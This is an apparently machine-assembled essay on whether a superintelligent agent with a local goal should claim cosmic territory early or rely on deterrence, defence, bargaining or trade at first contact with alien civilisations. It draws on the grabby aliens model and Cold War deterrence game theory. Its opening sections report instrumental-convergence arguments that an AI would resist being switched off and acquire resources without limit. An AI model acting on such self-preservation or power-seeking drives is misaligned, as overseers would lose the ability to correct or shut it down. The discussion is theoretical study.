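# Deterrence, bargaining and trade at first contact as alternatives to early expansion

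## The choice between claiming territory early and relying on arrangements at contact

A superintelligence is an artificial agent that far exceeds any human at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might aim to fill the universe with factories, or to keep one garden in good order. Keeping the garden is a local goal, which means that an agent can fully meet it within a small region, such as one star system, and would gain only safety from more territory.

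An agent with a local goal must still decide whether to claim distant space. It could expand early, claiming a large territory before it meets another civilisation so that it is safer or stronger when it does. Or it could stay small and rely on an arrangement that takes effect at first contact, when two civilisations of separate origin can first observe, signal or reach each other. It might threaten retaliation, defend itself well, agree on a border, or trade. If one of these works, claiming thousands of galaxies to protect something local is wasteful. But staying small could be an irreversible mistake if bargaining power at contact depends on what each side already holds.

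Nobody has observed first contact. Arguments about it combine well-established physics, game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and assumptions about motives, which are mostly guesses.

### Why a local goal might call for a large territory

The protective argument grew out of a more general one that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. The example in the accompanying talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot built only to play chess. The robot has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has reason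 to gather space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that a system gains safety by spreading copies of itself across many places, because damage usually strikes one place at a time, and that whoever reaches a region first can keep others from using it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied this reasoning to almost exactly this case. He argued that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as the space its home planet occupies, would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that work out better uses of the home region, or to strengthen the defences around it. If the goal is local in the strict sense, meaning the agent can fully meet it at home, the computers matter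 only so far as they improve security, so the argument rests on defence.

The argument also depends on expansion using few resources. Bostrom assumed that mature technology would include von Neumann probes, spaceships that repair and copy themselves. The whole expansion would then take about as many of the agent's resources as building and launching one working probe. Another star system may add very little safety, but claiming it uses almost none of those resources, so the agent keeps expanding. Bostrom also considered an agent that discounts the future, so that star systems gained a hundred million years from now count for almost nothing today. That agent would keep expanding too, because it discounts the resources used for later probes by the same factor as the probes' value.

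Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a starker case, in which an agent's only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The agent would build fortresses around the button and store energy to repair it. If using up one more star raised the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, the agent would use the star. The button takes up hardly any room, but the agent wants territory because more resources can always make it slightly more certain that the button will stay pressed. The entry exempts agents whose designers have both penalised large side effects and chosen goals that a bounded effort in a bounded region can satisfy, but not agents whose goals are merely small.

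Some philosophers object that cosmic expansion does not follow from most goals, because a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Bostrom repeated the general thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014). In reply, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points out that being a billionaire might help Gallow, but the money is not worth the time it would take to get, and the attempt might fail. Similarly, hoarding resources would only delay a superintelligence whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow also modelled an agent with randomly drawn desires and found no better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents that pursue some power need not pursue it without limit. Tarsney (2025) defends part of the older view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*.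 Power does help with most goals, in a sense that Tarsney makes precise, but an observer who does not know an agent's goals often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. Predictions are better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a superintelligence able to settle galaxies may well be such an agent.

The part of the objection about random desires does not apply to a local goal, because the goal is given, it has to last, and an outsider could ruin it. The other part still applies: a strategy can work and yet use far more resources than an alternative. Arbital illustrates this with plane tickets, since a $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Territory may likewise help to protect a local goal without being the best way to do so.

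Bostrom's text does not rule out relying on arrangements at contact. Its case for unlimited acquisition assumes that the agent has no significant rivals and that no other intelligent life inhabits the universe. Bostrom warned that possible rival superintelligences complicate the matter in ways nobody yet fully understands. This gap is awkward because defences on a cosmic scale would presumably be meant for use against rivals.

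### A model of expansionist civilisations

Whether rivals exist is unknown, but *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is a fairly explicit attempt to estimate how many there are and when they might turn up. It models "grabby" civilisations, here called expansionist, which spread steadily and change the regions they control. The model assumes that these civilisations all expand at the same speed, that their regions look clearly different from untouched space, and that they do not die out unless another expansionist civilisation displaces them. It also assumes that new ones appear at random places, with a chance that rises as a power of the time since the Big Bang, but never inside a region that another already controls.

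The power law comes from a theory of "hard steps" in evolution. A hard step is a transition, perhaps the origin of life or of complex cells, whose average waiting time is much longer than the time available. Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, a summary of a talk by Hanson, compares evolution to a burglar who has one night to pick several locks, each of which would normally take longer than that. The burglar will almost always fail, but the chance of success grows as *T* to the power *n*, where *T* is the time allowed and *n* is the number of locks. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

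Humanity looks early in this model. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, and a steep power law for when civilisations appear would put most of them far in the future, yet humans appeared less than 14 billion years after the Big Bang. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expansionist civilisations will soon have taken all the available space, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before that deadline.

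Hanson and colleagues fit the three remaining numbers using different evidence. They estimate the power from the Earth's history. If every step so far was hard, the wait before life first appeared (about 0.4 billion years) and the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life (about 1.1 billion years) should on average be equal shares of the planet's habitable span, which they put at 5.4 billion years. The longer interval implies about 4 hard steps and the shorter one about 12. They take 6 as a middle value for the power and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. They estimate the rate of appearance by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin. They infer that the speed of expansion is high because astronomers see no huge altered regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible as such regions, most of which would look far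 larger than the full moon, while very fast expanders would stay out of sight until just before they arrived.

Grabby Aliens (2021), the press release for the paper, reports that expansionist civilisations appear about once per million galaxies, expand at over half the speed of light, and could meet humanity's descendants in roughly a billion years. The paper gives a range of about 200 million to 2 billion years for the meeting. It also estimates that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies if they stop where they meet.

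These results come from a model that Hanson and colleagues themselves call plausibly over-simplified. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion is visible, because machines might spread quietly. If they do, an empty-looking sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding.

If the model is roughly right, an agent that stays at home should expect any visitor to be an expander, whatever most civilisations are like, because those that stay at home never arrive. Hanson and colleagues base their case for expansion on this kind of selection and treat individual motives as mostly irrelevant. This is some reason to expect expanders to exist, but it is very little evidence of how they would treat a small neighbour that wanted to be left alone.

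An agent that stayed home would have one star system, while the expander it met would have somewhere between a hundred thousand and tens of millions of galaxies. Staying home would delay contact, though, because two frontiers moving at the same speed meet halfway, while a single frontier has to cover the whole distance. If an expanding agent would meet its neighbor in one billion years, the neighbor would take roughly two billion to reach an agent that stayed home.

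The model stops at contact and makes no assumption about what follows, such as whether the two sides fight over volumes of space or keep peaceful borders. What happens after contact doesn't affect the model's explanation of why humanity appeared so early, which was its purpose.

### Light-speed delay

No signal travels faster than light, so an observer sees a distant civilisation as it was when the light left it. If the civilisation is expanding at close to the speed of light, its frontier follows close behind the light that reveals it. In an example from *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021), a blog post on Hanson's model, a civilisation a billion light-years away starts to expand at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The first light from the expansion reaches the observer after a billion years and the frontier after about 1.01 billion, which leaves about 10 million years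 of warning. At half the speed of light, the frontier would take two billion years and the warning would last one billion. The title of *Once we can see them, it's too late*, an account of the model by the computer scientist Aaronson, states the conclusion for fast-expanding civilisations.

The delay rules out the compromise of staying small, watching the sky, and expanding only if a rival appears. In the same example, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the rival's frontier is already within 10 million light-years when the first light arrives. If the observer then sends out its own probes at the same speed, the two frontiers meet about 5 million light-years from home, whereas they would have met at 500 million if both sides had started at the same time. Waiting therefore gives up about 99 per cent of the observer's reach in the direction of a fast expander, whatever either side's motives.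 The agent has to choose between early expansion and an arrangement at contact before it knows whether there is anyone to meet, and anything an arrangement requires, whether weapons, walls or goods to sell, has to be ready or nearly ready when the first light arrives.

### Four alternatives and a test

The writers who made the case for gathering resources also mentioned, mostly in passing, each of the main alternatives to it.

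Strategists use the term "deterrence by punishment" for preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The usual difficulty is that the attacker may not believe the threat, because carrying it out after an attack doesn't benefit the victim. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro credited the researcher Carl Shulman with a way around this that artificial agents could use. An agent could add to its goals a desire for retribution against whoever harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off. Revealing this goal to the other side would make the threat credible, because the agent would then want to carry it out.

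Defence, or deterrence by denial, means making an attack likely to fail or not worth the resources it would take. Bostrom counts perimeter defences among the reasons to acquire resources, and says such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth. But a planet has only a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. Whether defence requires a large territory depends on how many resources an attacker must use to overcome each unit used for defence, and Bostrom's argument does not address that ratio.

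The two sides could agree on a border that lets each keep what it has, or on some other division that both prefer to fighting. Hanson and colleagues mention this peaceful outcome. The agent with a local goal would be asking for a very small share, but the expander would still need a reason to grant it and to keep honouring the agreement.

Trade would give the larger side a reason not to conquer its neighbour. Omohundro lists trade among the ways a system might get resources that others hold, but the list also includes manipulation, theft, domination and murder. His argument does not establish which method on the list would take a strong civilisation the least effort.

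All four arrangements could fail, or they could succeed without helping an agent that has stayed small. It is therefore useful to ask whether each one is a substitute for territory or a complement to it. An arrangement is a substitute if it protects the local goal without more territory, and a complement if it works only for agents that already hold a lot of it.

An arrangement can be a substitute for land or a complement to it. A homeowner who fears that someone will build a tower next door can buy the neighbouring plot. A legal covenant that forbids tall buildings on that plot is a substitute, because it gives the same protection and can be held by someone who owns only one small house. But the covenant works because a court enforces it, and civilisations of separate origin have no shared court. A loan secured on property is a complement. It can help a family through a bad year, but the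 bank offers it only to people who already own property, and lends more to those who own more.

Early expansion is less valuable if an arrangement at contact can dependably substitute for it, because the agent can be safe without expanding, and more valuable if the arrangement complements it. For example, if civilisations at contact always traded peacefully, but on terms set by what each already held, an agent with a local goal could have more reason to claim territory early than if it expected no trade at all. Evidence that contact would be peaceful therefore does not by itself show that staying small is safe.

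In practice the result of the test will often be a matter of degree. A force that can retaliate has to be stationed somewhere, and a defended star system may need a few undefended ones around it to supply material and early warning. For an agent choosing between one star system and a million galaxies, an arrangement that needs a dozen systems is as good as a pure substitute, but one that needs a galaxy is much harder to classify.

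## Deterrence by threat of retaliation

During the Cold War, nuclear deterrence came to depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. If a country could lose all its missiles in a single attack, its enemy had a reason to strike first. Submarines that the enemy could not find removed that reason, because their missiles could still destroy the attacker's cities. An agent with a local goal might protect a single star system in much the same way. It would need a hidden force and a believable threat to use it, but it would not need to hold distant galaxies, so the threat of retaliation looks like a promising substitute for territory.

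### Korhonen's case against striking first

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argued that this kind of deterrence would work between the stars. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. Korhonen describes a potential attacker that has detected another civilisation, bears it no ill will, and considers destroying it in case it becomes dangerous later.

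American planners once took the same idea seriously. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the continental United States. The reasoning was that a war with some chance of breaking out each year will come eventually, and that a later war would be worse. There were moral and political objections to the plan, but Korhonen also stresses the practical objection that after 1949 some Soviet warheads would almost certainly have got through.

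Korhonen extends this lesson to interstellar distances by assuming that civilisations weigh risks against benefits and have little reason to destroy those that pose no threat to them. The argument also assumes that technology has practical limits, so even old civilisations can't make their homes invulnerable, and that no attack or defence always works. The remaining assumptions are that peaceful intentions are hard to verify and that nothing travels faster than light. Only the light-speed limit is established physics. The claims about attack and defence are guesses about engineering, and the first two assumptions are about motives.

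If the assumptions hold, the attacker has a much harder job than the victim because it must destroy almost everything that could hit back. The victim can retaliate even if only a little of this survives. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear stockpile.

An attacker must also find its targets, and its information about them will be out of date. Korhonen treated the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick. A million civilisations spread evenly through it, a number Korhonen calls highly optimistic, would be about 200 light-years apart. Light from the victim would take about 200 years to reach the attacker, and an attack at close to the speed of light would take another 200 to arrive, by which time the attacker's information would be at least 400 years old. With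 100,000 civilisations, the spacing is about 430 light-years and the lag almost 900 years. In that time the victim may have built habitats in the outer parts of its system, sent out colony ships, or overtaken the attacker's technology. The victim may also never have been weak, since an advanced civilisation could set out a primitive-looking decoy to draw hostile neighbours into the open.

Any survivors of an attack would know that they had a deadly enemy, and they might recover quickly. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people, growing by 1 per cent a year, would become 7 billion in little more than 700 years. That would in fact require growth of 2 per cent. At 1 per cent it would take about 1,400 years, which is still a short time for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

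Other civilisations could witness even a completely successful attack, conclude that the attacker was a danger to them too, and attack it first. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are civilisations related to the victim or the attacker, such as colonies, because independent civilisations are probably rare and related ones are likely to be in contact.

Korhonen sums up these difficulties in one equation. The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies all the essential targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third party able and willing to act:

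P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party)

An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of meeting each of the four conditions has an 81.5 per cent chance of meeting them all and an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment is 34 per cent.

Korhonen again uses the Cold War to judge whether odds like these would deter an attacker. One analysis of American and Russian forces treated the ability to hit any ten cities as an adequate deterrent, and the ten largest American cities held 24.5 million people, or 7.9 per cent of the population. Other analysts thought that about a million deaths would be enough. Korhonen concludes that a credible deterrent may need to threaten only 1 to 10 per cent of a total loss. If retaliation would destroy everything the attacker has, a 0.185 chance of it gives an expected loss of 18.5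 per cent, well above that range. If it would destroy only a tenth of what the attacker has, the expected loss is under 2 per cent, near the bottom of the range.

### Whether the four probabilities are independent

Multiplying the four numbers is correct if the conditions are independent, or if each number is the chance of success given that the attacker has met the conditions listed before it. Korhonen doesn't say which applies. Independence is doubtful, because better telescopes would help an attacker find targets, hit them and check that nothing was left.

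An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each of the four conditions faces a 0.05 chance of punishment if the conditions always hold or fail together, and a 0.20 chance if no two ever fail together. At 90 per cent, the range is 0.10 to 0.40. Korhonen's figures of 0.185 and 0.34, which assume independence, are close to the top of these ranges, so they may overstate the strength of deterrence.

The equation also counts every failed attack as punished. But survivors might not know who attacked them, or might prefer to stay hidden, as Korhonen concedes. If survivors able to retaliate did so only half the time, 0.185 would fall to about 0.09.

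Suppose an agent hides 100 small bases so that it can retaliate after a first strike, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each base's survival is independent of the others', at least one survives with probability 0.63. But if a sensor that can find one base can find them all, 100 bases are hardly better than one. An agent that relied on retaliation would want several kinds of base in several kinds of hiding place, so that one discovery could not expose the whole force.

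### Attacks that nobody can trace

The essayist Gwern reached the opposite conclusion in *Colder Wars*, which argues that mutual assured destruction will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. A nuclear first strike was tempting in the early Cold War because attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could defend against them, and the victim had too little warning to respond. Gwern argued that attacks between star systems have these features to a greater degree. An attacker could send comets into the inner part of a system, or accelerate a large body towards it from another star. Gwern was less sure that no defence would work, but assumed so for the sake of argument.

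The possibility of a devastating surprise attack doesn't by itself defeat deterrence, because second-strike forces are meant to retaliate after one. Gwern described two ways this might work. A fleet could wait silently in deep space, listening for a signal that the home system broadcasts in all directions, and set off for the enemy if the signal stopped. Alternatively, a civilisation could keep heavy objects flying slightly off course towards a rival, and correct their aim after an attack. Korhonen points out that when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, nobody has to decide on retaliation within minutes, as they might have in the Cold War, so there is time to check for a false alarm.

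Gwern's main objection is that the victim may not know whom to retaliate against. On Earth, satellites track a missile to its launch site, and isotopes in the fallout from a smuggled bomb would point to the country that made it. An interstellar attacker could use a comet from the victim's own outer system, and the wreckage would show only that the comet was local. The attacker could also take a comet from a third civilisation's system, so that the victim retaliated against that civilisation instead.

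Weak attribution undermines deterrence because it makes retaliation less likely to hit the attacker and more likely to hit an innocent neighbour. A threat deters a neighbour only if attacking would leave it worse off than holding back. Suppose ten neighbours look equally guilty and the victim will retaliate against one of them at random. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being hit, whether or not it attacked, so a neighbour that expects someone else to attack anyway cannot lower its risk by holding back. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a study of when an agent should strike another first, describes a related result by the economists Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky. In their model of imperfect attribution, potential attackers encourage one another, because each is more willing to attack when suspicion could fall on the rest.

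An attacker can stay anonymous only if there are several suspects. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, an agent that stayed home would probably be surrounded by one expansionist civilisation, so it would have little doubt about who had attacked. Attribution would be harder near the border between two expanders, where each might gain by framing the other. It would also be hard if an expander's colonies made their own decisions, since the victim might know which species was responsible but not which star system.

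Witnesses could help, since they might have seen the comet change course. But punishing the attacker is risky, and each witness would prefer another to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Dam reports that Navarro and Pereau (2026) applied it to interstellar strikes. Applied to punishment, the model implies that adding witnesses makes it less likely that anyone acts. Suppose that acting costs a witness 30 per cent of what it gains from having the attacker punished. In the equilibrium where all witnesses follow the same strategy, the probability that at least one acts is 0.91 with two witnesses. It falls towards 0.70 as their number grows, because each one relies more heavily on the others. Korhonen's hope that a crowded galaxy would police itself therefore depends on the witnesses having some way to coordinate.

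### Striking first out of fear

Two civilisations might attack each other even if neither wants anything the other has, because each may fear that the other will strike first and know that the other has the same fear. This is called the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argued that first contact is especially likely to set it off because the two sides can't reassure each other. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, people learn what words mean by watching how others use them in a shared situation. Civilisations sending radio messages between stars would have no shared situation and couldn't converse over any useful period, so they could receive each other's signals without understanding them.

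A small game shows how the trap works. The invented numbers below represent how much of what it values an agent keeps, with 100 for undisturbed peace. Both sides face the same choice with the same numbers.

| | Other side holds back | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds back | 100 | 0 |
| Agent strikes | 90 | 40 |

If the agent were sure of peace, it would hold back, because holding back is then worth 100 and striking 90. But if it were sure of an attack, it would strike, because striking is then worth 40 and holding back 0. If it assigns probability *p* to an attack, striking is worth 90 − 50*p* on average and holding back is worth 100 − 100*p*, so striking is better once *p* is above 0.2. The agent would therefore attack even if it thought peace was nearly four times as likely as war, and the other side would know this from working through the same numbers.

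Game theorists call war "risk-dominant" here because striking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to strike or hold back. According to *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, mutual hostility is risk-dominant between two sides with the same values whenever an agent loses less by attacking a peaceful opponent than it gains by attacking a hostile one. In the table, the loss is 10 and the gain is 40.

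A force that can retaliate makes striking first less attractive. If retaliation cut the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent from 90 to 50, the agent would strike only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 56 per cent, and peace would become risk-dominant. Weapons that work mainly when fired first have the opposite effect. If striking a hostile opponent destroyed part of its force before launch and raised the payoff from 40 to 60, the original threshold of 20 per cent would fall to 14 per cent.

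More weapons don't always mean more safety. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate predatory motives, where a side attacks for gain, from pre-emptive ones, where it attacks out of fear. They found that weapons always deter when both sides have complete information and can easily coordinate on peace, but not when the sides assess their situation differently and can't be sure what the other will do. According to Dam, they also found that where pre-emptive motives dominate, even a delayed outside intervention makes peace easier to keep. Third parties therefore have some value even if they arrive too late to save anyone.

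The trap depends on what each side believes about the other as well as on the payoffs. *Dark Forest Theory* formally analyses Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations destroy any others they detect. It shows that the novel's two stated axioms don't produce that behaviour without further conditions on what the civilisations know and can do. *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024) supplies such conditions in a simulated universe, where a strong civilisation may attack a growing one if it expects to be overtaken and can't read the other's intentions. But in that model attacks arrive instantly and a stronger civilisation always destroys a weaker one completely, so second strikes are impossible and the trap should be at its worst.

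Some critics think the trap comes from excessive caution. *Place Your Bets* (2023) describes the philosopher Steven Firth's argument that the two sides would do better to pursue the rewards of cooperation, since any civilisation able to travel between stars must already have learned to cooperate. In the table, this means a larger number in the top left and a lower *p*. Replacing the 100 with 200 would raise the threshold for striking to 73 per cent. Firth's argument might suit two curious and roughly equal civilisations, but it is less convincing when one side has a single star system and a local goal, because that side gains only safety from cooperation and may have little to offer in return.

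Jebari and Asker (2024) offer a different reply in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would be evidence of many others that nobody has detected. Since none of these has attacked, some mechanism may be holding them back, and if both sides believe this, they avoid the trap. Dam points out that the paper doesn't specify the mechanism.

Dam made the point about unseen parties more precise. Suppose an agent's neighbour is certain to attack it every turn. Over three turns, if nobody else acts, the agent survives 2.63 turns on average if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. But someone the agent has not detected might help it if it held back, or attack it if it struck. Dam proved that striking stays the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if it puts the probability that any unseen party will act at 44.5 per cent or less. Over 201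 turns the limit falls to 3.9 per cent. For a neighbour close enough to respond by the next turn, the limit is below one half for every course of action. Above the limit, the better choice depends on what the agent believes the unseen parties would do.

The theorem weakens any argument for striking first or holding back that considers only two sides. Ten of the sixteen treatments that Dam examined assume a known set of players. The theorem matters less if expansionist civilisations are as rare as Hanson and colleagues estimate, because an outside power might then take hundreds of millions of years to respond, though an unnoticed quiet neighbour could still act much sooner.

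### Whether a single star system can keep a second strike

Korhonen's time lag protects a victim from an attacker that launches from far away. An expander that had settled the surrounding stars would be only a few light-years away. It could study the victim's system for as long as it liked, and its information would be about ten years old when an attack arrived, rather than 400. If both sides had also reached the limits of technology, the victim could not invent anything new in those ten years.

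The target itself would be easy to hit. In an 80,000 Hours episode on war between galaxies, Wiblin says a civilisation is most vulnerable when it clusters around a few predictable objects, such as planets or a star. Nobody can see a laser attack coming, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Among other things, Wiblin advises a galaxy-scale civilisation to keep an invisible force for a second strike. An agent with one star system would have to keep that force away from the star and planets, in the outermost part of the system or in the space between stars.

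Such a force would not require much territory, and the agent would have enough energy as long as its star was intact. In one hour the Sun gives off enough energy to accelerate about 100 billion tonnes to half the speed of light, if machines could use all of it. That is enough to send 100 one-tonne probes to each of a billion star systems. But the agent would have to store the energy or launch the probes before an attack, and many of the probes might not get past the enemy's defences.

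Staying hidden for long enough is harder. A submarine has to avoid detection for a few months at a time, while an agent with a lasting goal might need to keep its bases secret for millions of years, possibly inside space that the expander patrols. If an expander had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a given base each year, the base would have a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden for a million years and a 0.005 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten million. The agent would have to keep moving or replacing its bases, and each movement might reveal one.

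Deterrence also requires the expander to know that the force exists, so the agent must prove that it has a fleet able to retaliate without revealing the fleet's location. It could demonstrate a weapon, but the expander might suspect that the agent had no others.

The threat also deters only if the expander believes it. Korhonen's survivors have a reason to retaliate, since they want to live and their enemy may return, but an agent whose only purpose was to protect one garden has no such reason once the garden is gone.

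The problem may be easier to solve for this agent than it was for nuclear powers. A government that had lost its missile bases but not its cities would have had a strong reason not to retaliate, because the enemy could then destroy the cities too. An agent whose local goal has become impossible gains nothing by retaliating, but it also has nothing left to lose, so even a slight built-in desire for retribution, of the kind Shulman proposed, would be enough to make it retaliate. A fleet that launches automatically when the home signal stops would also work.

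Either solution works best against total destruction. An expander could instead take one outer comet, then another, then a moon. After each small loss the agent would still have its garden, and full-scale retaliation would put the garden at risk. Thresholds for retaliation might help, but the expander could stay just below them. A very sensitive automatic fleet might also start a war over an accident.

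### The size and motive of the attacker

In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk about encounters on the scale of galaxies, Sandberg maintains that mutually assured destruction does not work at large enough scales. The published summary gives no reason, but the distances involved may explain why. Retaliation can travel no faster than light, so it would take hundreds of thousands of years to cross a large galaxy and hundreds of millions to cross the larger territories in Hanson's model. Distant parts of the target civilisation would have time to prepare or move. On the largest scales, the universe expands so quickly that nothing sent from some regions can ever reach others, so no weapon could destroy a civilisation that occupied both.

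The same threat might work well within one solar system. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) reports the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's argument that the threat of mutual destruction could keep the peace between space colonies. Every colony would have a dome, and a large enough hole in it would kill thousands.

An agent with one star system can't come close to threatening everything that a large expander owns. Even 1 per cent of a total loss, the bottom of Korhonen's range, would be about a billion star systems for a civilisation that held one galaxy of 100 billion stars, and 1,000 galaxies for one that held 100,000.

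But retaliation can deter an attacker without destroying it. An expander that wants the agent's star system for its matter and energy stands to gain one system. If attacking carries a 0.185 chance of retaliation, the expander breaks even when retaliation would destroy between five and six of its systems. At a 0.34 chance, the threat of losing three is enough to deter it. These numbers stay the same however much the expander owns, provided it values each system equally. A small, well-hidden force could therefore deter an attacker whose only motive is territory.

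An expander that attacks to remove a future threat makes a different comparison, because its whole holding may be at stake. If retaliation would destroy 1 per cent of that holding and has the same 0.185 chance of happening, the expected loss from attacking is 0.185 per cent. Attacking then looks like the smaller risk if the expander thinks the agent has more than about a 1-in-540 chance of someday destroying the whole holding. A larger expander would lose a smaller share to the same retaliation, so an even lower chance would be enough.

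Building more weapons may not help against this motive. If the agent's fleet could do as much damage in an unprovoked strike as in retaliation, a larger fleet would increase the expander's expected losses from attacking and from waiting in the same proportion. The expander would still attack if it thought an unprovoked strike more likely than retaliation. The agent needs a force that is very likely to respond to an attack and very unlikely to strike otherwise, and it has to convince the expander of both.

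Sandberg's point about scale also implies that a very large civilisation has less reason to strike first out of fear. If a neighbour with one star system could not destroy it by retaliating, that neighbour could hardly threaten its existence in any other way. The neighbour could become a serious threat only by growing, and an expander that held all the surrounding stars would have a good chance of noticing. An agent that visibly stays small may therefore be safer from such a strike than one that has begun to claim territory, though hidden bases would make it harder for the expander to tell the two apart.

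However, the whole civilisation might not make this decision together. Korhonen expects colonies light-years apart to make their own choices about war. A colony at the next star might have only one system, and retaliation by a single hidden fleet might destroy it. That could make the colony easy to deter, but it would also give it the most reason to strike first out of fear.

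## Defence, and making territory worthless to an attacker

A threat of retaliation deters only an attacker that believes it. Defence, or deterrence by denial, is more credible because everyone expects an agent to defend itself. It also suits an agent that wants to look harmless, since a shield can't reach a neighbour's territory and so gives the neighbour no reason to strike first out of fear. However, a laser powerful enough to stop incoming weapons might also be able to hit distant targets.

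Whether one star system can protect itself this way depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit spent on defence. The balance varies with terrain and technology. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* says that mountains favour defenders and open ground favours attackers. It mainly argues that the balance in Earth orbit is shifting towards defence now that some constellations contain thousands of satellites. Spreading out is also the main defence in speculation about much larger wars.

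### War between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a hypothetical war between two galaxy-scale civilisations, and Wiblin presented the analysis in 2026. Each side has reached the limits of technology and can use most of its galaxy's energy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. The attacker can use beams, fast projectiles or invasion fleets.

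A laser beam arrives without warning. The attacker could surround many of its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that catch nearly all of a star's light, and aim all their lasers at one spot. Wiblin puts the combined power at 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The beam could still hit a star or a planet, whose path is easy to predict. A habitat that changed course from time to time would be much harder to hit.

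If a habitat changes its velocity by 1 kilometre per second just after the light the attacker uses to aim has left it, it could be about 17 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrives, ignoring gravity. If the attacker widened the 10³⁵-watt beam to cover every place the habitat might be, the beam would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth. A change of 1 metre per second would not be enough, because the attacker would have to cover a disc with a radius of only about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance, and the beam would be over 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth.

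A projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light needs no explosives, because each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026). In the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, it could survey the galaxy ahead, choose a target and steer towards it. But it travels slower than light, so a defender that saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare.

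The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Lasers could melt its surface, blind its sensors and push it sideways by more than its engines can correct. A sideways push of 1 metre per second, a thousand years before impact, shifts the projectile by about 32 million kilometres. Deflection takes far less energy than launching the projectile did, and Wiblin considers this difference the main source of the defender's advantage.

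Dust helps the defender too. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a grain hitting a probe that was moving close to the speed of light would explode like a small nuclear device. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, a milligram of dust would release as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. Wiblin suggests that defenders could scatter dust along the likely approaches to their galaxy to slow projectiles and light them up.

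An invasion fleet has the hardest task because it must stop when it arrives. Its engines would point their exhaust at the defenders, perhaps for thousands of years, which would make it very easy to see. It would also have to carry the fuel for braking. If the exhaust left the engines at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would have to begin braking with about 2.5 million tonnes for each tonne it brought to rest, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light would need 243 tonnes. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's analysis, points out that a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel. However, the sail would glow as it slowed down, so the fleet would still be visible.

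An invader's best hope might be a single self-copying machine that slipped in unnoticed. It could build weapons inside the defender's galaxy, close to its targets and with recent information about them.

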